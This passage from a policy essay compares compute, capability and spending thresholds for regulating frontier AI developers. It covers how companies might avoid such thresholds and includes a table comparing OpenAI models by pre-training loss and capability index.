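A percentage cap is harder to avoid by splitting than a fixed one. If the limit is 50%, a company with 100 units of compute may use 50 for research, and splitting into four companies with 25 units each would leave that total unchanged. But the exemption for smaller developers in SB 27 brings the problem back, because the law covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues worry that smaller companies outside the law could do research with a large developer's models and that the results would get back to that developer. Adding up the compute of its affiliates would not prevent this, because the large developer would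 not need to own those companies.

Other proposals would stop particular models. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds that would trigger a pause in development. Under either rule, a covered developer could lose the whole value of a model.

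### Triggers based on capability or spending

A better trigger would have to cover a group even if it divided itself, and cover the most advanced developers even when they train with less compute. Thresholds that count compute per model do the first well but are getting worse at the second. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would help, but at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, it would offset only about 1.3 years of progress.

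A capability trigger applies to a model that reaches a stated score or can perform a stated dangerous task. A group can't divide a model's score among subsidiaries, because the model performs the same whoever owns it. The group might still avoid the trigger by building several models that are dangerous only when used together, unless the tests cover combinations of models.

The trigger would also find advanced models that took little compute to train, if the tests are good enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The funder Open Philanthropy has judged that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that tests for dangerous capabilities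 miss unknown ways a model might fail. It would use such tests to adjust a compute threshold over time, not to replace it.

The choice of measure also matters. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan's reply shows how much such a limit would miss by leaving out reinforcement learning. The figures below, from 机器之心's report of the reply, compare OpenAI models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks.

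| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss. To make a capability index look worse, the developer would have to sell a worse product or report false results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

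A spending trigger fails the first test unless it counts affiliates together, but it does better than a compute threshold on the second. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore spend billions learning how to make its final training run small. A spending trigger would still miss a company that copied the result cheaply.

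Combining triggers can remove this advantage. SB 27 counts a developer's research spending only if it concerns models above 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could avoid the cap with little loss by working with smaller models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) instead suggests using compute first to identify the models that need attention, then tests of capability and risk to inform decisions about them. If group-wide spending could also trigger the first stage, a developer could not escape it just by training more efficiently.
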